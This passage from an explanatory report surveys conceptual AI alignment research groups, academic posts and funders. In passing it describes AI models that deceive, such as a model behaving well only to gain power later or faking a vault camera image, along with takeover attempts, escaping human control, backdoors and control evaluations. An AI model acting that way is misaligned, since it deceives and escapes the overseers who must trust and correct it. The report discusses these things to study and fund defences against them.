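| A way to spot outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Mostly on hold; nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture |

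The last row is mechanistic anomaly detection, which was ARC's answer to the ELK problem. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

### Matolcsi's objections and the reply

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. He published his reasons in spring 2025, and ARC told readers about them on its blog.

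Matolcsi's biggest worry was that a network's internals can't explain everything it does. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the reasons for that lie in American history. ARC therefore has to accept some regularities without explaining them. But someone could then accept "this model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, and miss a model that behaves well only to gain power later. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which regularities to accept this way. He had noticed that ARC often put off its hardest questions until it had dealt with this problem.

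He also asked how to decide where a search for explanations should look. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two facts. A search designed to find deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering gravity, which the model never learned, before reaching the parts of the network that could contain deception.

Explanations that refer to goals also worried him. We explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent people have the job of putting it there. We could likewise explain why a camera shows a diamond in its vault by saying that a competent AI system has the goal of making the camera show one. That explanation is equally good whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture, so we can't use it to detect a fake.

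Christiano replied under the post in 2026, after his return to ARC. He agreed that ARC's earlier position on brute facts had been worrying and said that it had changed. When a system consists only of computation, such as a network that plays chess against a known opponent, ARC now expects to explain everything about it. It accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world, where its method should prefer the simplest facts that account for the network's performance. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well when asked to" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would not select it.

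Christiano thinks the question of where to spend effort has also mostly gone away. ARC now looks for a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would describe all the structure training put there. The explanation can leave out patternless detail, and the estimator would capture more of that detail as it got more computing time. Christiano accepted part of the objection about goals, acknowledging that if an AI system builds another one, ARC's method can't guarantee that the new system is aligned.

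This answers the argument about brute facts, but it makes the first steps of the plan harder, as Christiano acknowledges. ARC now has to explain everything in a purely computational network, and so far it has more or less managed that for 32 parameters. Matolcsi, the critic who knew the old agenda from the inside, has not judged the new one. He told Christiano that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

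A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected on different grounds, arguing that whether an action fits what someone intended depends on the person, their circumstances and what they have misunderstood, none of which is in a network's weights. Even a perfect explanation of the network would therefore not settle which outcomes are acceptable. Christiano had told another reader that ARC's tools would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. He suggested instead using them to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, which should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He called this far from bulletproof, because a system might take over in a way that no investigation would notice.

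### An agenda that others can work on

Matolcsi's account also describes working in a small group with an ambitious founder. Soon after joining ARC, he offered to write up its plans for the public. He kept putting it off because he could never present them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of them. He blames himself for much of ARC's silence about its agenda in those years. But if a full-time employee can't explain the plan after 15 months, new people will struggle to criticise or extend it, and the group can't easily grow.

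The sampling benchmark has made it easier to hand work to outside researchers. Winer calls the work on estimators extremely easy to divide up. He imagines asking one academic to extend the MLP result to transformers, the networks behind language models, and another to work on a problem from physics. Neither would need to know Christiano's view of alignment, let alone share it, because anyone can check whether an estimate beats sampling. The problem of real-world inputs still requires too much background to hand over this way.

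Christiano's plans for ARC depend on that change. As executive director, he intends to spend most of the next six months on the research agenda, which he sees as the best backup if existing alignment methods fail. He still works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton still leads research under him. ARC expects to hire researchers again within a few months, and it is already looking for a chief of staff and an automation lead.

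The chief of staff would manage hiring, communication, fundraising, the operations staff and everything else except the research direction. In a group of four to eight people, the researchers do most of this work.

The automation lead's job is less usual. ARC's researchers already use AI systems heavily, and the new hire would build better tools, secure access to models and computing power, and hand over as much of the technical work to AI as possible. A numerical score makes this feasible, because an AI system can try many versions of an algorithm and keep the best. The public contest is partly a trial run for this approach, and contestants may use language models as much as they like.

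ARC's staff are unsure what they will learn from contest entries that AI systems mostly wrote. ARC is studying random networks only as a step towards trained ones, and an algorithm can score well without producing an idea that carries over to trained networks. The contest will therefore have a separate prize for the best idea in a technical report. ARC also warns that contestants could cheat the program that counts computing operations, so good scores need a human check.

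### Smaller groups

CORAL has two people and is organised almost entirely around the learning-theoretic agenda of its director, Vanessa Kosoy. The agenda includes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can reason when none of their hypotheses is exactly true. Newcomers need to learn mathematics that few others use, and Kosoy is the obvious person to teach it, which takes time from her own research.

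Dovetail, the five-person agent-foundations group that Alex Altair leads, runs a fellowship in which newcomers work for a fixed period on a problem close to the group's own. Fellows are a smaller commitment than employees for a group that size, and the fellowship serves as a trial, much like ARC's ten weeks. It also gives fellows some of the learning time that Möhn never found a funder for.

Timaeus and Simplex each started from a theory that already existed outside alignment. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant parameters, to study how networks develop during training. Simplex, founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, uses computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to study how networks represent past inputs. Both groups also run experiments, so their work is only partly conceptual. Using an existing theory helps with recruitment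 because some physicists and mathematicians already know it. Others can learn computational mechanics through MATS, where Shai and Riechers mentor a stream on their work and meet participants in person early on to teach them the background.

ACS and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) are instead organised around a subject. ACS, a Prague group of about five people led by Jan Kulveit, studies interactions among human and artificial agents. CLR, in London, tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, for example through conflicts between AI systems, and has brought in newcomers through a summer research fellowship. Members of such groups can use different methods and disagree about which theory is right, as long as they care about the same subject.

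The staff figures for CORAL, Dovetail and ACS come from McAleese's September 2025 count, when all three were active. They can go out of date quickly because the groups are small. CORAL, for example, had two staff.

### One agenda or several

A group gains most from pursuing a single agenda when the problem can be split into parts that people can work on separately. Suppose two theorists have a 10 per cent chance of making an agenda work. Three pairs on unrelated agendas then have a 27 per cent chance of at least one success, so putting all six people on one agenda is better only if the extra four raise its chance above 27 per cent. At ARC before 2025, four more people might have added little, because new staff struggled to understand the plan. With a benchmark and a list of separate estimation problems, they could add a lot.

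The weakness of this design is that a failed agenda affects everyone in the organisation. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That would let the field move on, but ARC would by then have hired people specifically for the failed agenda. It is somewhat reassuring that ARC survived dropping most of its early approaches to ELK, though it had fewer people to redirect then. MIRI's agent-foundations programme, by contrast, came to an end.

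A nonprofit that hosts several research agendas can survive losing one, but its teams have less reason to stay together. ARC was briefly a host, with a theory team and ARC Evals, which tested what AI models could do. The teams worked separately and shared an organisation mainly for convenience. ARC Evals became the better known of the two and then left to become an independent organisation, METR, but in 2025 Matolcsi still had to explain to readers which ARC he had worked for.

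Hosting several theories has another drawback. If only one or two people work on each, they may have no colleague who knows the mathematics well enough to find a mistake, and the organisation may lose the agenda when they leave.

ARC now gets some of the benefits of a host institution from its landlord, Constellation, which provides the office and meals. People from different organisations eat together, so a visitor in 2025 could meet a new group by changing tables at lunch. Each organisation still chooses its own problems and staff, and the others don't have to close if one fails.

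## What do universities give theorists, and what do they ask in return?

A professor with tenure can work on one problem for twenty years, change direction without asking a funder, and keep the job if the problem turns out to be hopeless. A researcher on six-month grants can't do that, and neither can the staff of a nonprofit like ARC, whose jobs depend on one research agenda. In return, the university expects papers, teaching, graduates, and work that makes sense to colleagues who have never thought about alignment.

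### How a group keeps theory going

The university pays the professor's salary, though in the United States usually for only nine months of the year. Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate and work under a professor for two or three years) mostly live on grants that the professor raises. Some students have fellowships. CHAI's *Our People* page lists one student at the Berkeley centre with a fellowship from a US defence programme and another with one for research on cooperative AI. In many departments, students can also earn a stipend by teaching if their adviser runs out of money. A lost grant therefore seldom ends a doctorate, whereas Möhn had to look for a software job.

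Students also get years of paid learning. The thirteen former CHAI doctoral students whose start and end dates are on the centre's page took about five and a half years on average. A doctoral programme covers the two years of study that Möhn never found a funder for, with three years left over.

Universities also provide company and criticism, which a theorist working alone in Kagoshima lacked. Students present half-finished proofs at seminars, where people from neighbouring fields ask why the obvious approach doesn't work. Later, anonymous referees, including some with no interest in alignment, read the paper.

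### What the university expects

Students need several publishable results to finish, at a fairly steady rate, which rules out some of the work that conceptual alignment most needs. Suppose a student spends two years looking for the right definition of a goal and ends up with four definitions that fail. An independent researcher could post all four on LessWrong, and a grant fund might be impressed, but referees would mostly want a theorem. A careful adviser will therefore steer the student towards a smaller problem likely to yield one within a year.

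Postdocs have less time to develop a new agenda. On a two-year contract, they have to apply for the next job after about a year, so the agenda has to produce something almost immediately.

Hiring committees also need to recognise the topic. Departments advertise posts in fields such as machine learning, game theory or algebraic geometry, and committees compare candidates within the field. An alignment theorist usually has to be a good candidate in one of those fields first. The professors in the four groups below all were. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Vincent Conitzer became known for his work in game theory, Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer and logician, and Scott Aaronson is best known for work on quantum computing and computational complexity. Duke promoted Conitzer straight from assistant to full professor in 2011, according to Carnegie Mellon University,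 which hired him in 2022 to lead a new lab. He was already an established professor when he began to build a group around AI risk, which would have been much harder for someone with the same interests who had just finished a PhD.

In return, students give up salary. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average stipend for a computer science doctorate at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Professors have less time for research because they also teach, sit on committees and write grant applications. A university can also close a group despite its reputation, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

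### Berkeley, Pittsburgh, Melbourne and Austin

CHAI is the largest of the four groups. Its page lists 10 faculty, 7 research fellows and 20 doctoral students, but these numbers overstate its size. At least four of the faculty work at other universities, and one entry still describes a July 2018 move as upcoming. A CHAI researcher's figure of 18 technical staff, from a comment on McAleese's post, is probably closer.

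Theory is a minority interest there. About nine of the 20 doctoral students mention theoretical work in their entries, and about six of those connect it with alignment, on a generous reading. Several combine it with experiments. Ben Plaut, a postdoc, wants safety methods that have a theoretical basis, can be tested on current systems and might scale to very advanced ones. This approach is sensible, and the work is easier to publish than pure theory. Michael Cohen, another postdoc, does more conceptual work. He has identified conditions under which an AI system that plans far ahead would escape human control, and has designed idealised agents that avoid those conditions.

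Most of the centre's known money came from one source. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Counted from the award date of January 2021, the five years ended in January 2026, and there is no obvious public record of a successor grant. CHAI is still active, and the organisers invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

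The centre's page also shows where people go afterwards. It lists 15 former doctoral students:

| Where they work now | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofits (FAR.AI, METR, MATS, the Center for AI Safety) | 5 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta | 5 |
| Universities, as professors | 3 |
| Other companies | 2 |

One of the three professors is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT. His doctoral work included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, CHAI's best-known theory. Two thirds of the 15 went to AI companies or safety nonprofits, so much of Berkeley's contribution to the field is training people who later publish under another organisation's name. Most of them no longer do conceptual work.

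Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), does a much larger share of theory. In his 2023 talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer described the lab's interest in tragedies that happen when AI systems interact. His example of a tragedy of the commons was a conference session in which each speaker gains by overrunning a five-minute slot, so they all overrun and the audience misses lunch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer*, he explains that designers can make AI agents fundamentally unlike people, which may offer new ways out of such situations.

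A student can work on AI risk and still publish in a field that hiring committees know, because some problems in AI risk have exact answers and an existing audience among game theorists. In a standard example from game theory, two programs have to choose between cooperating and cheating, and each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Programs, unlike people, may be able to read each other's code, and then both can follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program's code is the same as this code". If one owner switches to a program that cheats, the other program cheats too, so neither owner gains by switching.

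McAleese counted eight full-time equivalents in the group. Tewolde, one of its doctoral students, lists complexity theory, mathematical optimisation and deep learning among his methods. Caspar Oesterheld was the lab's assistant director while still a doctoral student, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which suggests it had few senior people. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, gave the lab $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, a grant that has since ended. On its *Announcements* page, the foundation promised another $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. If each person costs $100,000 a year, the combined $3.5 million would pay for eight people for a little over four years.

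Daniel Murfet's group is no longer based at a university. He was still working on singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne in May 2024, when Filan's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) appeared. His MATS profile says he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that had grown up around his ideas. *Announcing Timaeus* (2023) credits him with establishing its research agenda while he was a mathematician at Melbourne. Timaeus now pays his salary instead of a mathematics department, and much of the work there is experimental.

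Some theory work continued at Melbourne after Murfet left. His doctoral student Gerraty uses methods from quantum field theory to study the geometry that singular learning theory describes. Another of Murfet's students, Liam Carroll, has worked on the same theory in all three settings. He wrote a master's thesis under Murfet in 2021, then worked as an independent researcher on a grant, and later joined an Australian nonprofit in a post that Timaeus partly funds, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. The university contributed little money to his career, but he learned the mathematics there.

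Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin is the hardest to assess. The best evidence of its alignment work is a single paper by John Dunbar and Aaronson. An Open Philanthropy grant called "Computational Complexity Theory with AI Alignment" funded the paper, which is pure theory and addresses a question from ARC.

### A conjecture from ARC, taken up in Texas

Eric Neyman set out ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture in 2025. Roughly, the conjecture is that whenever a program behaves in a way that would be astronomically unlikely by chance, there is a reason that someone could write down in a form a computer can check quickly.

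The precise version uses random reversible circuits, which are arrangements of randomly chosen logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. It has the rare property if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs behave randomly, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

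The conjecture is that a fast program, the verifier, can take a circuit and a proposed explanation and accept or reject the explanation. It would accept at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the rare property, and none for 99 per cent of random circuits.

The 99 per cent matters because it lets the verifier wrongly accept up to about 1 per cent of random circuits, so an explanation can count without being a proof. One bad input is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that it has the property requires ruling out every bad input, and nobody knows a general way to do that with a short proof.

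For alignment, an output ending in zeros stands for a catastrophic action. If the conjecture is true, a system that never takes that action, though it would be expected to by chance, has some structure that explains why. If it is false, many circuits may behave in ways that have no findable explanation, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say we should expect to find such circuits inside AI models.

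Dunbar and Aaronson asked what the conjecture should be for neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about than logic gates are, but they did not test it. The calculation above works only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Other researchers had already proved this for random reversible circuits, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks with the same property.

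They took networks with random weights, scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, and followed the correlation between a network's internal values on two different inputs. In a very wide network, each layer changes this correlation by a fixed formula that depends only on the activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input. One common choice is ReLU, the rule from the earlier two-input example that replaces negative numbers with 0. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

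| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU with its average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

ReLU makes different inputs more correlated with each layer. Its output is never negative and averages about 0.4, so every input adds the same positive amount to what the next layer receives. Subtracting that average makes the correlation shrink instead, eventually by about a quarter per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the correlation between two inputs falls exponentially towards zero with depth if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over bell-curve inputs, as long as neither input is a multiple of the other. If the average isn't zero, the correlation doesn't approach zero. Tanh, another common activation function, already averages zero.

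The result has limits. It relies on an approximation from a textbook on deep learning theory, and the finite width of real networks adds errors of about 1/*n* for width *n*. To make those errors as small as the remaining correlation, the width has to grow exponentially with depth for most activation functions. The proof also shows only that the dependence between these networks' outputs is polynomially small, whereas for circuits of a reasonable size it is exponentially small in the size of the circuit.

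Dunbar and Aaronson end with a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. It concerns a rare property, that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an all-negative output. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As they state it, though, the property doesn't look rare. Each output number is negative half the time, so an input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so on average one of them gives an all-negative output, and if the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks, which is impossible. This is easy to fix by applying the property to only half of the output numbers. A network with *n* = 20 should then have about 1,024 bad inputs, and having none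 is as unlikely as in the circuit example.

The Texas researchers brought knowledge of related research, which a group of four to eight people can't easily maintain. Dunbar and Aaronson connected ARC's question to a textbook theory of wide networks and to earlier findings that tanh networks tend towards complicated functions and ReLU networks towards simple ones. ARC contributed a question that outsiders can work on without accepting its plan for aligning AI. Winer hopes outsiders will work on estimators in the same way.

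### What academics think of alignment

This kind of exchange would have been less likely ten years ago. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

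Some of the suspicion was about the field's style and associations. It grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI outside any university, and much of its discussion took place on LessWrong alongside posts about transhumanism. The suspicion was also about substance. Krueger has written that certain claims common on LessWrong, such as that AI systems will be rational agents, make established researchers think that people there are very confident and know very little. This hurt conceptual work most, because that work starts from those claims. A theorist can't show a sceptical colleague a misbehaving model, as an experimenter can, and has to persuade them that the assumptions are worth considering.

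Attitudes have changed a lot since then. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia is "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, which draws on the same students but isn't a university programme, rose about twentyfold in three years.

It's less clear that theorists have gained much from this. Saphra's field, interpretability, studies what goes on inside AI models and is mostly empirical. She and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language had taken up a popular branch of interpretability partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Those incentives will lead professors to whichever part of safety has the most students and money, and conceptual work has little of either.

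On the other hand, some of the usual reasons for leaving academia don't apply to theorists. Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate at CHAI and founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, says computer science departments aren't set up to train the largest models, and Krueger says many researchers think they have to join a company to study them. Neither problem would have hindered Dunbar and Aaronson.

Academia's slowness is a problem for everyone, especially students. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 and takes as long as CHAI's former students did will finish in early 2032. Anyone who expects AI to outdo human researchers before then has a good reason to take a six-month grant instead, even though it is insecure.

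Nobody seems to keep a regular count of students or posts in alignment theory, so the evidence on jobs is indirect. Universities have begun to set up centres whose remit includes alignment. In October 2026, the University of California San Diego announced one that will bring together data science, computing, the arts and the humanities to study alignment, evaluation and human oversight, as Fox reported in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*. Such a centre could hire people for their alignment work without requiring them to qualify first as game theorists or geometers. But its stated focus is how people can understand, evaluate and trust AI agents, which suits people who test models at least as well as people who prove theorems.

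## Who funds the groups, and on what terms?

Most funders of conceptual alignment research have no separate budget for it. They fund AI safety in general, so theorists compete for the same money as people who test models, train newcomers or work on policy. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of who gives what, lists the totals for these shared budgets. Its compiler calls many of the figures best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row.

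| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Average grant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | $1.8 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | $390,000 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | $370,000 |
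| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | – |

The averages, calculated by dividing the digest's figures, show a problem for small theory groups. At $100,000 per person per year, an average Coefficient Giving grant would fund a two-person group like CORAL for almost nine years.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. About 70 of its staff work on AI safety. They usually seek out grantees but also take applications. Their grants can last for years. CHAI's covered five, and in November 2022 ARC got $1.25 million for two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*.

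Technical alignment used to be a small part of this giving. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals in technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, put a star next to its favourites and a dagger next to those with a high bar. It encouraged applicants choosing between areas to avoid the daggers and ideally pick a star. The first four areas all have stars:

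- inputs that make a model break its developers' rules, especially by accident
- control evaluations
- models with deliberately planted faults, known as backdoors
- new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour

All four call for experiments on language models. A proposal for a control evaluation, for example, had to describe a set of realistic tasks, a team building safeguards and a team trying to get past them. A theorist with only a conjecture could not write such a proposal. Theorists fitted better in two unstarred areas further down the list: estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's problem, and developing theory about what neural networks tend to learn.

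A year later the same funder, Coefficient Giving, backed Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory and closely related experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

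Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Daniel Murfet, who had already left Melbourne for Timaeus. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalent staff within two years. Even 40 is more than the 31 theorists in the generous reading of McAleese's table, though many of the new staff will be engineers and experimenters.

The founders argue for theory partly because they think it helps AI systems do research. They want AI to do much of the work, and they expect it to produce plenty of results that only look like progress. Proofs, like experiments, help them catch such results. This reasoning favours theory that can already be turned into mathematics. Researchers still looking for the right definition of a goal benefit less, although Resolution has a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere.

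### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has long been more open to agent foundations than most funders. Its rounds grew from $19.86 million in 2024 (SFF, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) to $34.92 million in 2025. It expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

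Tallinn delegates most of the judgement about how much to give each applicant, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains. Each of twelve evaluators, called recommenders, draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much to rely on each recommender. Software combines all the curves, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

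Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to split between two groups. The recommender values the first dollar to group A at 10 points and the first dollar to group B at 6, and each value falls by one point for every $10,000 that group receives. The best split is $70,000 for A and $30,000 for B, because the next dollar is then worth 3 points in either group. A group can get funded even if only one recommender values it highly, as long as Tallinn trusts that recommender.

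Theory groups relied on this in 2025. Six recommenders worked in the main track and three each in the fairness and freedom tracks. The table shows ten recipients that do conceptual work, though PIBBSS, ACS and Timaeus also do other work. The totals include smaller sums from an average of all the recommenders, so the two middle columns don't always add up to the totals.

| Recipient | Total | From the main track | From the freedom track | Conditional on outside donations |
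|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS | $706,000 | $17,000 | $689,000 | $306,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $251,000 | $195,000 | – |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $80,000 | $195,000 | $206,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $108,000 | $120,000 | – |
| AFFINE, an agent foundations network | $244,000 | $43,000 | $161,000 | – |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 | – |
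| James Payor | $202,000 | $105,000 | $34,000 | – |
| CORAL | $140,000 | $47,000 | $71,000 | – |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | $69,000 | $59,000 | $70,000 |

The ten groups got $3.79 million, or 11 per cent of the money recommended in the round. Six main-track recommenders together allocated $29,000 to PIBBSS and ACS, while three freedom-track recommenders allocated $1.69 million. Either group could have lost most of its grant if a different person had held one of those three seats.

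The matching pledges in the last column are also a risk, because Tallinn pays them only as other donors give. For example, if the five people at ACS cost $100,000 each a year, its $400,000 in unconditional funding would last less than ten months. If ACS also raises $306,000 elsewhere and Tallinn matches it dollar for dollar, the total would last two years. SFF gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost in its evaluation, and hoped the pledges would make them less dependent on SFF.

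Some of the money arrives earlier, through what SFF calls speculation grants. Wentworth received $200,000 of his eventual $258,000 this way. Payor's speculation grant was $210,000, slightly more than the round later recommended for him.

### Government money

UK AISI's Alignment Project gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had £27 million, or about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects, which *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applicants, and the 60 it funded were under 8 per cent of applicants but more than half of the shortlist.

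According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a researcher AISI assigned to them, and a separate panel then assessed the revised proposals. The guidance sets no standard grant length. It requires applicants to apply through a university, a nonprofit or a company, which excludes theorists working alone unless an organisation takes them on.

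AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones, and makes exceptions only in special cases. A £450,000 project lasting two years costs £18,750 a month. A university can easily cover that until AISI pays, but a nonprofit with two staff and little in the bank might have to pay salaries late if a single payment were delayed. Milestones are also awkward for theorists, who can't guarantee that they will prove a result by a given date.

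The project has drawn in theorists from well outside the field. UK AISI chose research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT received funding to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to AI systems. Part of their project is about what a system should remember and forget about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which they hope will help steer models towards safer outcomes.

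In February UK AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Several members of the alignment team that ran the project are founders or staff of Resolution.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, spends more, but on one programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme includes experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. That is a lot of money for mathematics by the field's standards. But ARIA chose the problem before it chose the people, so the programme is of little use to a theorist with a different agenda.

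### Smaller sources

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy, made 27 grants from a $10 million AI safety programme in 2025. It mainly funds academics and also contributed to the Alignment Project. At a seminar in March 2026, Ohio State University briefed its faculty on calls for proposals from both Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (TDAI, *Event Recap*, 2026). A theorist with a university post can apply to such a call without setting up an organisation.

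Conitzer's lab has relied on money for research on cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation promised the lab $3 million, which came from a Swiss nonprofit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures and still lists the subject among its priorities. The Astera Institute pays for Steven Byrnes's fellowship.

### What one donor's decision can do to a budget

ARC's 2022 grant was worth $625,000 a year. Not all of it was for theory, because ARC also housed the team that became METR at the time. The grant is still a useful example of how a small theory nonprofit depends on its main donor.

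A hypothetical group has four researchers, each costing $200,000 a year including payroll taxes, office space and a share of the administration, so it spends $800,000 a year. One donor gives $625,000, or 78 per cent of that, and smaller donors cover the rest. The group has $400,000 in the bank, enough for six months if all income stopped.

If the main donor doesn't renew, the group loses about $52,000 a month, and its savings last just under eight months. If it immediately lets two of its four researchers go, it loses about $19,000 a month and its savings last 21 months. A group with the same spending and savings whose largest donor gives only 30 per cent could keep all four researchers for 20 months.

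Eight months is not long enough to replace the money through SFF's yearly round. Applications for 2026 closed on 22 April, and SFF planned to announce results in the autumn. A group that lost its main grant in May would have to wait until the next spring to apply and might not hear until that autumn, about 16 months after the loss. Lightcone Commons' new quarterly rounds would help a lot, since a group could get an answer before its savings ran out. But a Commons grant to replace $625,000 a year would have to come out of a round shared with the whole field.

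After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, ARC said it would return the $1.25 million it had received from FTX's foundation. Open Philanthropy gave ARC a grant of the same amount in the month of the collapse.

A donor can also influence research without withdrawing money. A group that gets three quarters of its funding from one donor will read that donor's list of preferred topics carefully. If the list has stars next to experiments, the group has an obvious reason to add a few to its next proposal.

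### Money from AI companies and their staff

AI companies already fund some outside theory. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside conceptual work matters most if today's methods fail to scale, because companies concentrate on those methods. OpenAI also said its money would not influence which projects were chosen, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, but AISI's guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined after the original deadline for decisions, so its claim is plausible for the first round, but the rules would let it have a say in later rounds.

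Donations from company staff are harder to trace. In July 2026 Resolution was still writing about an "enormous influx" of money that might come through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market flotation. Just under half of the increase in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s forecast comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors made their money from Facebook. Longview, which advises rich donors, reported that its total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Some of that may be from company staff, but the digest doesn't break it down by donor.

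The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has begun making grants. The $250 million in the table is a rough extrapolation from its grants and plans for all its causes. Its programme on AI risks also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so conceptual alignment may get little of the money. For now, the big change for theorists in 2026 is Resolution's grant, which is more than 40 times what the ten SFF recipients got in 2025.

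### Is money the limit?

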